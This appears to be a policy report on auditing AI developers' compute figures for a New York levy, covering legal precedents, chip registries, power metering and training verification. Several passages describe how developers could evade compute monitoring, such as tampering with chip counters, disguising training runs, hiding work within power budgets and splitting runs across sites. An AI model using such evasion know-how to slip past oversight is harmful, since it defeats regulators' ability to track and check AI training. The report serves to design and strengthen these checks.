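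In March 2022 the environment ministry named four firms it accused of producing or passing false data. It said one had altered test reports and coached clients in making fake coal samples, and another had verified reports without doing the work properly. A verifier can't detect a false report by comparing it with a laboratory certificate that contains the same false data. The ministry later lowered the default value, which reduced the gain from a false test, and a 2024 regulation bars a firm from both preparing and verifying emissions reports in the same province.

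If an AI law required an audit of compute figures, the auditor would need the raw records from the chips or the cloud company, not just the developer's summary. The independent audits in Illinois's SB 315 concern safety obligations more than compute. If developers choose and pay their auditors, the Gujarat evidence is a reason to doubt the results. The conflict of interest would be worse than it was in Gujarat because an auditor would have only a few possible clients, each worth a great deal.

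The small number of developers also makes the reform cheap. Checking a random 20% of four developers would mean less than one check a year, so New York could recalculate every figure instead and pay the auditors from the assessment it already charges.

### Pension funds that audit payrolls

American pension funds shared by many employers have long checked the headcounts that those employers report. Each employer reports how many of its workers a union agreement covers and pays a weekly contribution for each one, so leaving people out saves it money. Because the funds have thousands of employers, they rely on these reports and audit a random selection.

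In December 1979 the Central States funds, which served members of the Teamsters union, asked to audit a group of 16 trucking companies. The companies said the agreement did not cover 60% of their staff and refused to show those employees' records. The dispute reached the Supreme Court in 1985 as *Central States v. Central Transport*. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the trustees relied on the elementary auditing principle that an auditor checking how someone made a selection has to look at a larger set. An auditor who sees only the people the employer counted can't find the ones it left out.

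The Supreme Court ordered the companies to allow the audit, rejecting an appeals court's view that a fund must first show "reasonable cause" to think that a particular worker belonged in the plan. The appeals court had suggested that unions, the Labor Department and the workers themselves could catch employers who cheated. The Supreme Court reasoned that a union might trade away a fund's interests in a bargain with one employer. The Labor Department said it lacked the resources, with about 900,000 benefit plans filing reports, and Congress had not given it the power to sue employers for contributions.

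The funds won because the employers had signed trust agreements that let trustees examine the employers' records, and the Court found this reading consistent with federal pension law. Funds still use the ruling. The Second Circuit (2022), a federal appeals court, applied it to a hospital with about 1,400 employees, where a nurses' benefit fund wanted payroll records covering other employees as well as nurses.

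The 60% in the trucking case corresponds to the chip-hours that a developer labels as research, testing or customer service. Officials who may inspect only the runs that the developer calls training will find its arithmetic correct. A law should let them see the records of every large job on the developer's chips and decide for themselves which jobs count. The developer can fairly object that those records reveal what it is working on. An outside auditor bound to secrecy could read them and pass on only the totals.

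### User counts and the EU's supervisory fee

The European Union already charges large online platforms and search engines for the cost of supervising them, and the main legal dispute over this levy has been about counting users. Under the Digital Services Act, the levy applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission divides the cost mainly by user numbers and caps each company's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide profit. The first round came to about €45 million. Platforms publish user counts but calculate them differently, so the Commission used a common method to work out the numbers for the fee.

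Meta and TikTok sued. TikTok said the method counted people twice if they used both a phone and a laptop, and that it was paying other platforms' share because loss-making companies owe nothing under the cap. On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions for both companies. It held that the counting method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act (a general regulation that Parliament and the governments can block), not in decisions addressed to individual companies. The Court did not rule that the counts were wrong, and it kept the fees in place for up to twelve months after the judgments became final so that the Commission could correct how it had adopted the method.

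New York could make the same mistake, because the department has not yet decided which measure to use. A published rule would be safer than settling the question through bills, which would let a developer challenge the method without having to defend its own figure.

A week earlier, the same court had ruled that a company bears the risk when its records are missing. The fashion retailer Zalando sells its own goods and those of other sellers, and only its sales for others make it a platform under the Act. Its site had more than 83 million monthly users, but Zalando estimated from its sales that only about 31 million should count, which would have kept it below the threshold. The Court held that because Zalando couldn't show which users had seen other sellers' offers, the Commission could count every user.

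The same presumption would be useful for compute. If a developer couldn't show which chip-hours went into research, all of them would count as training, which would give it a strong reason to keep good logs. Large companies with engineers to spare could comply more easily than startups, so the rule should probably apply only above a certain size.

### Which records exist for compute

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues list ways governments could see who is training large models, including required reports from cloud providers and developers and an international registry of AI chips. They describe compute as easy to measure, report and verify. That is true of chip-hours but much less true of operations, which depend on how fully the chips are used. They also warn that such reporting could leak sensitive commercial information,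 and they disagree among themselves about which options are desirable.

| Record | Who holds it | What it can show | Who can get it now | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud invoices | The cloud company | Chip-hours rented | Tax officials or prosecutors, case by case | Doesn't show what the hours were for |
| Chip sales | Chip makers and dealers | The most a developer could have computed | Export officials, for sales abroad | Resale, and no routine report of domestic sales |
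| Electricity bills | The utility | Energy used at a site | Virginia, for its charge | Names the site's operator, not its tenants |
| Investor filings | The developer | Spending and contracts | Anyone | Money, not operations; few private companies file |
| Staff disclosures | Engineers and accountants | The purpose of each run | Nobody, unless they come forward | Fear of dismissal |
| Rivals' complaints | Other developers | That a figure looks implausible | Any authority that will listen | Rivals have no access to the logs |

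Cloud invoices are the most useful record for a developer that rents its chips. The developer and the cloud company also have some opposing interests. A spends about $6 million on chip rental for each unit of compute, and it can deduct that rent from its taxable profit. Hiding one unit's invoice would save A $0.4 million in levy but add $1.26 million to its federal income tax. The conflict is weaker when the developer makes a loss, since it has no taxable profit to deduct the rent from yet, or when the cloud company owns a large part of the developer.

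No American law requires cloud companies to routinely report these figures. Businesses generally have to tell the IRS about payments to freelancers, but not payments to corporations. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models. The rule would not have covered American developers, and the department doesn't appear to have finalized it. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers themselves to report very large training runs, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

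Authorities can still request records in particular cases. If Congress wrote a levy into the tax code, the IRS could summon a cloud company's records about a customer. New York's Attorney General can subpoena third parties when investigating repeated or persistent illegality. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can require documents from the developer but not from its suppliers. Authorities use these powers once they suspect something, whereas the Danish system works because third parties file reports every year, whether or not anyone is under suspicion.

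Google trains its models mostly on its own chips in its own data centres, so a rule about cloud invoices would miss one of the largest developers. Records of chip sales would be the next best check. A company that owns 10,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second can perform at most about 3.2 × 10^26 operations in a year. If it declared 0.2 × 10^26, its chips would have averaged about 6% of their peak, well below the usual range. The company might have an explanation, such as chips that arrived in November, but officials would know to ask for one. Google designs many of its own chips, so the record would have to come from the factory that makes them.

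Electricity bills can be used in a similar way, though with a wider margin of error because some chips are more efficient than others. They are most helpful when a site's consumption differs greatly from what its occupants' declarations imply. Matching the bills with cloud invoices would need a law that lets agencies exchange data. Mexico's social security agency and tax authority had no agreement to exchange data until June 2002, although both collected money based on the same wages.

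Investor filings help because a company that wants to look small to the levy authority still wants to look large to shareholders. The Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax published their research spending when they listed in Hong Kong, and a false figure in a prospectus can bring lawsuits and criminal charges. SpaceX now has to publish accounts too, but they cover the whole group, so an official would still have to separate the AI business from the rocket business.

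### Staff who come forward

Staff are the only outsiders to the decision who know what a training run was for. Present AI laws protect them unevenly.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose work is assessing or managing critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer who keeps the training logs or an accountant who pays the cloud bill would notice a false compute figure, but may not qualify for the act's protection. If not, they would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government.

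New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so staff depend on the state's labour law. That law is fairly broad and covers former employees and some contractors who reasonably believe the company is breaking the law. In the EU, the general directive on whistleblowers has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. *Certified Safe* called for stronger federal protection in the United States. A bill on AI whistleblowers has been before Congress since 2025 but does not appear to have passed.

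Protection from dismissal is a weak motive to report for someone who holds shares in the company, but some older American laws also offer money. Under the federal False Claims Act, a private person can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. If that applied to A's saving of $2.67 million under the cost-sharing levy, triple damages would be $8 million and the whistleblower's share would be $1.2 million to $2.4 million. New York's false claims law also offers rewards, though it may not cover a cost-sharing levy. The IRS pays similar percentages in large tax cases, and its reward program would cover a token tax written into the tax code.

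Rewards may also attract weak claims, especially where the definition is vague. An engineer who thinks the right utilisation figure was 40% but sees 30% on the form might sue over a disagreement about method. Clear rules on how to count compute would therefore make whistleblowers more useful and developers more honest.

### What rivals can work out

Under a cost-sharing levy, the other payers lose money when one of them underreports. Shared pension funds face a similar problem because one employer's missing contributions can leave a shortfall for the rest, so the funds give their trustees a contractual right to audit employers. New York's developers have no equivalent of these trustees acting for them.

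They could learn more than they might expect from their own bills. In the earlier example, four developers share $40 million in proportion to compute, and B has used 30 units. If the state publishes the total cost, B can calculate the total compute that everyone reported:

reported total = total cost × (B's units ÷ B's bill)

If A hides 10 units, the reported total falls from 100 to 90 and B's bill rises from $12 million to $13.33 million. B doesn't learn who is responsible, but it may be able to guess, because it has hired engineers from the other three companies and buys chips from the same suppliers. With only two payers, each could calculate the other's reported figure exactly.

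Some developers would regard this as a leak of trade secrets, and a rule that let rivals demand an audit could invite harassment. New York could limit both problems by letting any payer ask for an independent check, with the auditor telling rivals only whether the shares had changed. The payer who asked could be required to pay for the check if the figures were right. For B, which would be overpaying by $1.33 million, asking would often be worth the risk.

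## Checking compute use directly

An auditor settling such a complaint would need a way to measure compute without relying on the developer's own totals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an April review of 20 hardware-level methods, found no independent technical check on compute figures in the EU, the United States or Britain.

The authority needs only the number and type of a developer's chips to assess a levy on capacity. For a levy on total use, it also needs to know how heavily the chips were used. For a levy or reporting duty tied to training, it must know which chip-hours went into which model. The number of chips is the easiest of these to check and the purpose they were used for is the hardest, so the choice of levy base largely determines how much checking the authority has to do.

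### Counting the chips

The most direct method is a registry that gives every advanced chip an identifier and records each owner from manufacture to disposal. Ansari rates this as near-term, meaning it needs engineering but no fundamental research. It is feasible because fewer than two dozen factories worldwide made advanced chips in 2023. A registry would miss chips sold before it began and unreported resales.

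A location check can confirm that a registered chip is where its owner says. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip at most 1,000 km away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a Georgetown University research centre, calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial", warns of significant shortcomings, and recommends physical inspections to follow up leads.

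The chip industry has moved towards these checks under pressure over smuggling to China. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that some overseas cloud companies must use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies which chips they have and where. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. In March the industry's trade association had called the tracking requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act untested and possibly unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, though they never put it in writing (Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026)). The act was still a bill in early December, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional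 push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

These tools are meant to show which country a chip is in. That would be enough for a federal levy, but New York's Act depends on whether a developer works at least partly in the state, and a circle of 1,000 km around Albany includes Ohio and Virginia. Servers closer to the chips would narrow the circle.

Inspectors can also visit a site and compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the records. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate on-site inspection as established and highly effective, but invasive. A company might still deceive the inspectors. In a 2026 indictment, prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro smuggled chips to China and put dummy servers in their place, with copied labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed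 as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to check people's credentials and test whether the machines work. They rate video inspections as less effective, partly because a company could use AI to fake the footage.

Export inspectors look for chips that have gone missing, whereas a levy inspector looks for chips that nobody declared. Like the auditors of the pension funds, the levy inspector therefore has to draw the sample from the whole floor, not from the developer's list. If a fraction *f* of the chips there are undeclared and the inspector checks *k* at random, the chance of finding at least one is

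1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If 5% of the chips in a building are undeclared, checking 60 at random gives an inspector about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, whether the building holds 5,000 chips or 100,000. Random checks don't help if the undeclared chips are in a building the inspector doesn't know about.

### What outsiders can estimate

Satellite images and power data can reveal large data centres, which need substations and cooling equipment that are visible from above. Infrared cameras can also detect the heat they give off. When the mayor of Memphis said in 2025 that xAI was running only 15 of the 35 gas turbines at its data centre, an environmental law group published thermal images showing heat from 33 of them.

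Even with an exact power figure, estimates of compute can differ by a factor of nearly two, depending on whether the site has Nvidia's H100 chips or its older A100s.

Estimates of training compute can be tested when a developer later publishes its figures. In 2019 researchers at the University of Massachusetts estimated the carbon emissions of a Google experiment that searched automatically for better model designs. Google's engineers, who had the records, later calculated that the estimate was 88 times too high. The researchers had assumed that the search trained full-sized models, when it used much smaller ones, and this assumption alone inflated the estimate nearly 19 times.

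Outside estimates of compute are much more accurate when a company publishes some details. One estimate for DeepSeek-V3 is about 12% below the figure calculated from the company's own parameter and token counts. Meta's disclosures allow a stricter test, because it reported both 3.8 × 10^25 operations and 30.84 million H100 hours for its largest Llama 3.1 model. An outsider who knew the exact hours, but had to take utilisation from the 15% to 50% range in the literature, would have estimated between 1.6 × 10^25 and 5.5 × 10^25 operations, which is from less than half the reported figure to 45% above it.

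The hours are easy to get wrong. Meta also reported 419 hardware failures during 54 days of training the model on 16,384 chips, a figure that *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) repeats. Anyone who took those 54 days for the whole run would have missed almost a third of the chip-hours.

For OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, Rahman has only outside estimates from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25, a third below New York's threshold. If it were too low by the same factor as the lowest Llama estimate, the true figure would be about 1.5 × 10^26, well above the threshold. Such an estimate gives a regulator a reason to ask questions, but it would be poor evidence for a bill or a fine.

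### Measuring how hard the chips ran

AI chips already count their own operations. Ansari notes that the H100 has counters for operations, memory use and power, but engineers designed them for debugging, and whoever runs the machine can access them through its firmware. A developer could alter the readings to understate its compute. Tamper-resistant counters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

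A meter on the power cable avoids this problem because the developer doesn't control it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much computing could escape even a perfect meter. The energy a machine uses is

energy = declared operations × *r*₁ + hidden operations × *r*₂ + overhead

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the energy per operation in the declared and the hidden work. The meter gives only the total. The energy per operation depends on the number format and on the data, which the developer chooses. On A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues measured 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for operations in one common format. An inspector has to accept 2.19 as honest. If the declared work really cost 1.10, the rest of the energy could have powered hidden operations, some of which cost as little as 0.51.

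In theory, the hidden work can reach at most 1.16 times what the machine could do at full speed in the declared format. The ratio can exceed 1 because simpler number formats run faster. In a real test, Kimpson and colleagues hid 0.41 of a machine's capacity without raising its energy use above the honest range. The theoretical ceiling falls as the inspector learns more. The next table applies this ceiling to a cluster that could perform 100 units of compute a year at full speed, under the earlier levy of $0.4 million per unit.

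| What the inspector knows, added row by row | Most compute the meter could miss (units) | Levy on it ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Power use, and the number format of the declared work | 116 | 46.4 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 34 | 13.6 |
| That any hidden work resembles two language-model jobs tested | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| That the chips never stood cold | 5.9 | 2.4 |

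The lower rows depend on conditions that inspectors can't yet meet. Re-running the work helps only if the inspector knows the chips' clock speed, and no method of observing it from outside is ready for use. Without the clock speed, the ceiling stays at about 100 units. The measurements come from single chips' own energy counters, and nobody has extended the calculation to a whole data centre. For now, a power meter can't replace the developer's logs as the basis for a bill.

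### Telling training from other work

Power readings are much better at showing what kind of work is under way. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. The site's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm, which does not appear when chips answer users' requests. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm as it drifts. In simulations where the operator did not try to hide training runs, the program recognised at least 96% of them from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The meter has to take at least two readings a second.

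A 1% false-alarm rate would mean about three false alarms a day at every honest site. Kimpson and colleagues reduced false alarms to roughly one site in a thousand by combining a full day of readings. The program still caught at least 87% of day-long runs that used the most effective disguise they found. These results come from simulations, and any other load with a similar rhythm would also trigger an alarm.

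A probe on an individual chip gives more detail. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped one to the supply cable of an Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program trained only on the declared work, which was idling and answering requests, flagged anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among requests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, probes on 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so an authority would have to sample chips or require several matching alarms.

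The method also depends on an accurate reference recording. If inspectors forget to record one kind of declared work, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, so they notice the mistake. If the operator runs training during the recording, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of trouble. Inspectors can test the monitor by running known training, but Kimpson found that this doesn't expose every corrupted reference.

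Software can also classify work from the chips' counters. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier that learned from more than 1,400 records covering over 100 hours, including 59 training jobs disguised as other work. Kimpson cites 98% accuracy for a counter-based classifier, falling to 43% on one previously unseen disguise. The developer could also tamper with the counters.

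These tests would be useful against developer A's false claim in the previous section that 10 units of training were work for customers. If A did that training at a site that it said only answered requests, power readings there could reveal it. The tests would help much less at a site where A openly trains models every day, because A could describe one large run as several smaller ones, and the power use would look like training either way.

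### Re-running part of a declared job

To check how much compute went into one model, an inspector can repeat part of the training. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientists' claims about their models, shows the steps:

1. The developer divides the run into segments. For each one, it saves a checkpoint (a full copy of the model's state) and a list of the data used.
2. It publishes a hash of these records, a short code that would change if anyone altered them later.
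3. A random number that didn't exist when the developer published the hash picks the segments to check.
4. The inspector restarts from the saved checkpoint, repeats the segment and compares the result with the developer's.

The results rarely match exactly, so *SciCheck* measures the gap between them relative to how far the model moved during the segment. The inspection formula applies here too, so if 5% of the segments are false, 60 checks have a 95% chance of finding one. An inspector also has to rule out records that pass the check even though the declared training never happened. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests restricting what a valid run can look like, for example by requiring code with the structure of ordinary training.

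Researchers have tested such methods only on small models. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) certified runs of models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and certification slowed training by up to 19%. DeepSeek-V3 is more than 300 times the size of the largest of these models.

Most of these systems are designed to catch people who claim more training than they did, while a developer facing a levy wants to claim less. Re-running catches some underreporting too. If A leaves out the last quarter of a run, the declared records end at a different model from the one it released. But the declared chain is still complete if A leaves out a failed attempt or a separate research run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data traffic in a cluster as raw evidence of compute use, though its method doesn't address undeclared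 machines either. An inspector needs a count of the chips to know whether the declared jobs account for all their hours.

### What the checks reveal

Developers will object that inspectors could learn their trade secrets. This objection is weak against counting chips but strong against re-running workloads. That is a problem for the authority, because the checks that reveal the most are also the ones that can settle the hardest question.

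| Method | What it checks | Ansari's rating | What it reveals about the business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Number of chips | Near-term | Purchases, and so plans for growth |
| Timed location checks | Where chips are | Near-term | The sites a company uses |
| Site inspection | Number of chips | Usable now | Equipment, layout and suppliers |
| Power metering | Load, and signs of training | Usable now for coarse checks | When large runs start and stop |
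| Tamper-resistant counters | How hard chips ran | Needs research | How efficient the company's software is |
| Re-running or certifying training | Compute in a particular model | Needs research | Potentially the model's design, data and methods |

A probe close to a chip could reveal much more confidential information than a meter for a whole site, which reveals little. In earlier work cited by Kimpson and colleagues, researchers recovered details of a model's design from a chip's magnetic emissions. An authority that used such probes would have to protect the recordings as carefully as the developer protects its code, or process them on site and keep only the alarms.

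*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes doing the re-running in a data centre that both sides trust. The developer would hand over the full record of the run there, and inspectors could check practically every property of the run. Liu and Sharma's method instead uses a published certificate that others can check without seeing how the developer trained the model. Secure areas on the chips could in principle allow the same kind of check, but Ansari notes that current versions don't work across many chips at once, as frontier training requires.

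New York needs only one number from each developer to divide its costs by compute. An outside auditor bound to secrecy could supply that number with an estimate of its error. The auditor would still learn the developer's secrets, so the choice of auditor would matter more than the technology.

### Work spread over several sites

Rahman finds that a developer could spread training over several sites that each fall below a registration threshold. This matters most for rules that require large clusters to be registered. A yearly levy that adds up all of a developer's sites has no per-site threshold, so splitting up the training would gain the developer nothing unless it also hid some of the sites.

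Rahman considers a chip registry with location checks one of the best countermeasures. Distributed training is less efficient and so needs more chips, which makes it hard to avoid a registry that covers most of them. However, many chips already in use lack the firmware for location checks, and this gap will last until they are retired. Rahman would register clusters by memory as well as speed, starting at 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100 chips. By Rahman's estimate, this would raise the cost of secretly training a model with 10^25 operations by about half, while research workstations and ordinary servers would stay exempt.

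An evader who runs many sites also needs more installers and technicians than one who runs a single site, and any of them could report the evasion. Rahman recommends rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. The Senate has passed a similar scheme for chip smuggling, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, and Rahman would extend it to unauthorised training. Short-notice inspections have a precedent in nuclear arms control, where the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 a year. Auditors could also look for companies that split chip purchases into small lots, as banks look for suspiciously split deposits.

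Rahman advises against limiting internet speeds or monitoring traffic. Speed limits would burden everyone else, and a determined developer could get round traffic monitoring.

Spreading out training to save on a levy would make little sense. Rahman estimates that, for a model trained with 10^25 operations, spread-out training over slow connections costs about three times as much as ordinary training, and calls the extra cost "economically unpalatable" at present. A company might pay it to escape a ban, but is unlikely to do so to avoid a charge of a few per cent.

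### Billing a levy and finding a hidden run

An authority needs far more precision to bill a levy than to find a hidden run. To get developer A's $16 million bill right to within 5%, it must know A's compute to within 2 units out of 40. Even in the best case, the power meter leaves an uncertainty of 5.9 units.

A hidden run of 10^26 operations would keep 100,000 chips busy for about 29 days at 40% utilisation, or about 8,350 five-minute periods. A detector that recognised training in only a tenth of those periods would still raise about 830 alarms, ten times as many as it would at an honest site if its false-alarm rate were 1%. That difference would justify an inspection even without an estimate of the run's size.

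The most thorough checks could cost more than the levy. On a run with $139 million in chip rental, a 19% slowdown would cost up to $26 million. Re-running 60 of 10,000 segments would cost about $0.8 million, plus access to a cluster large enough to hold the model. With equal shares of $2.6 million, as in the earlier New York example, spending $0.8 million to check one run would be hard to justify for the levy alone.

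On-site inspections are also expensive. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for 2027 for the agency that enforces chip export controls, over 40 times New York's budget for its Act. Avellar and Grunewald say even this would not fully close the agency's resource gap. They would reserve inspections for high-risk cases.

A levy only needs checks that deter ordinary companies, not ones that would stop a hostile government. Ansari argues that making cheating cost more than complying is enough to deter such companies. In small-scale tests, the most effective disguise against the site meter needed 93% more compute to train an equally good model. Hiding a unit that way would cost A about $5.6 million in extra chip rental, 14 times the levy it saved. A fairly simple meter would therefore make disguise unprofitable. A could still make ordinary false statements, but the authority can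 compare those with invoices and chip counts.

Stronger checks make more sense when a reporting duty is at stake, because escaping the rules can be worth more to a developer than escaping the levy, and a hidden model might be dangerous. If export controls lead to a registry and location checks for most advanced chips, a levy authority could use those records at very little extra cost. The requirement Nvidia announced in November applies to some cloud companies outside the United States, so New York would still need a separate rule to get the same data from domestic developers.
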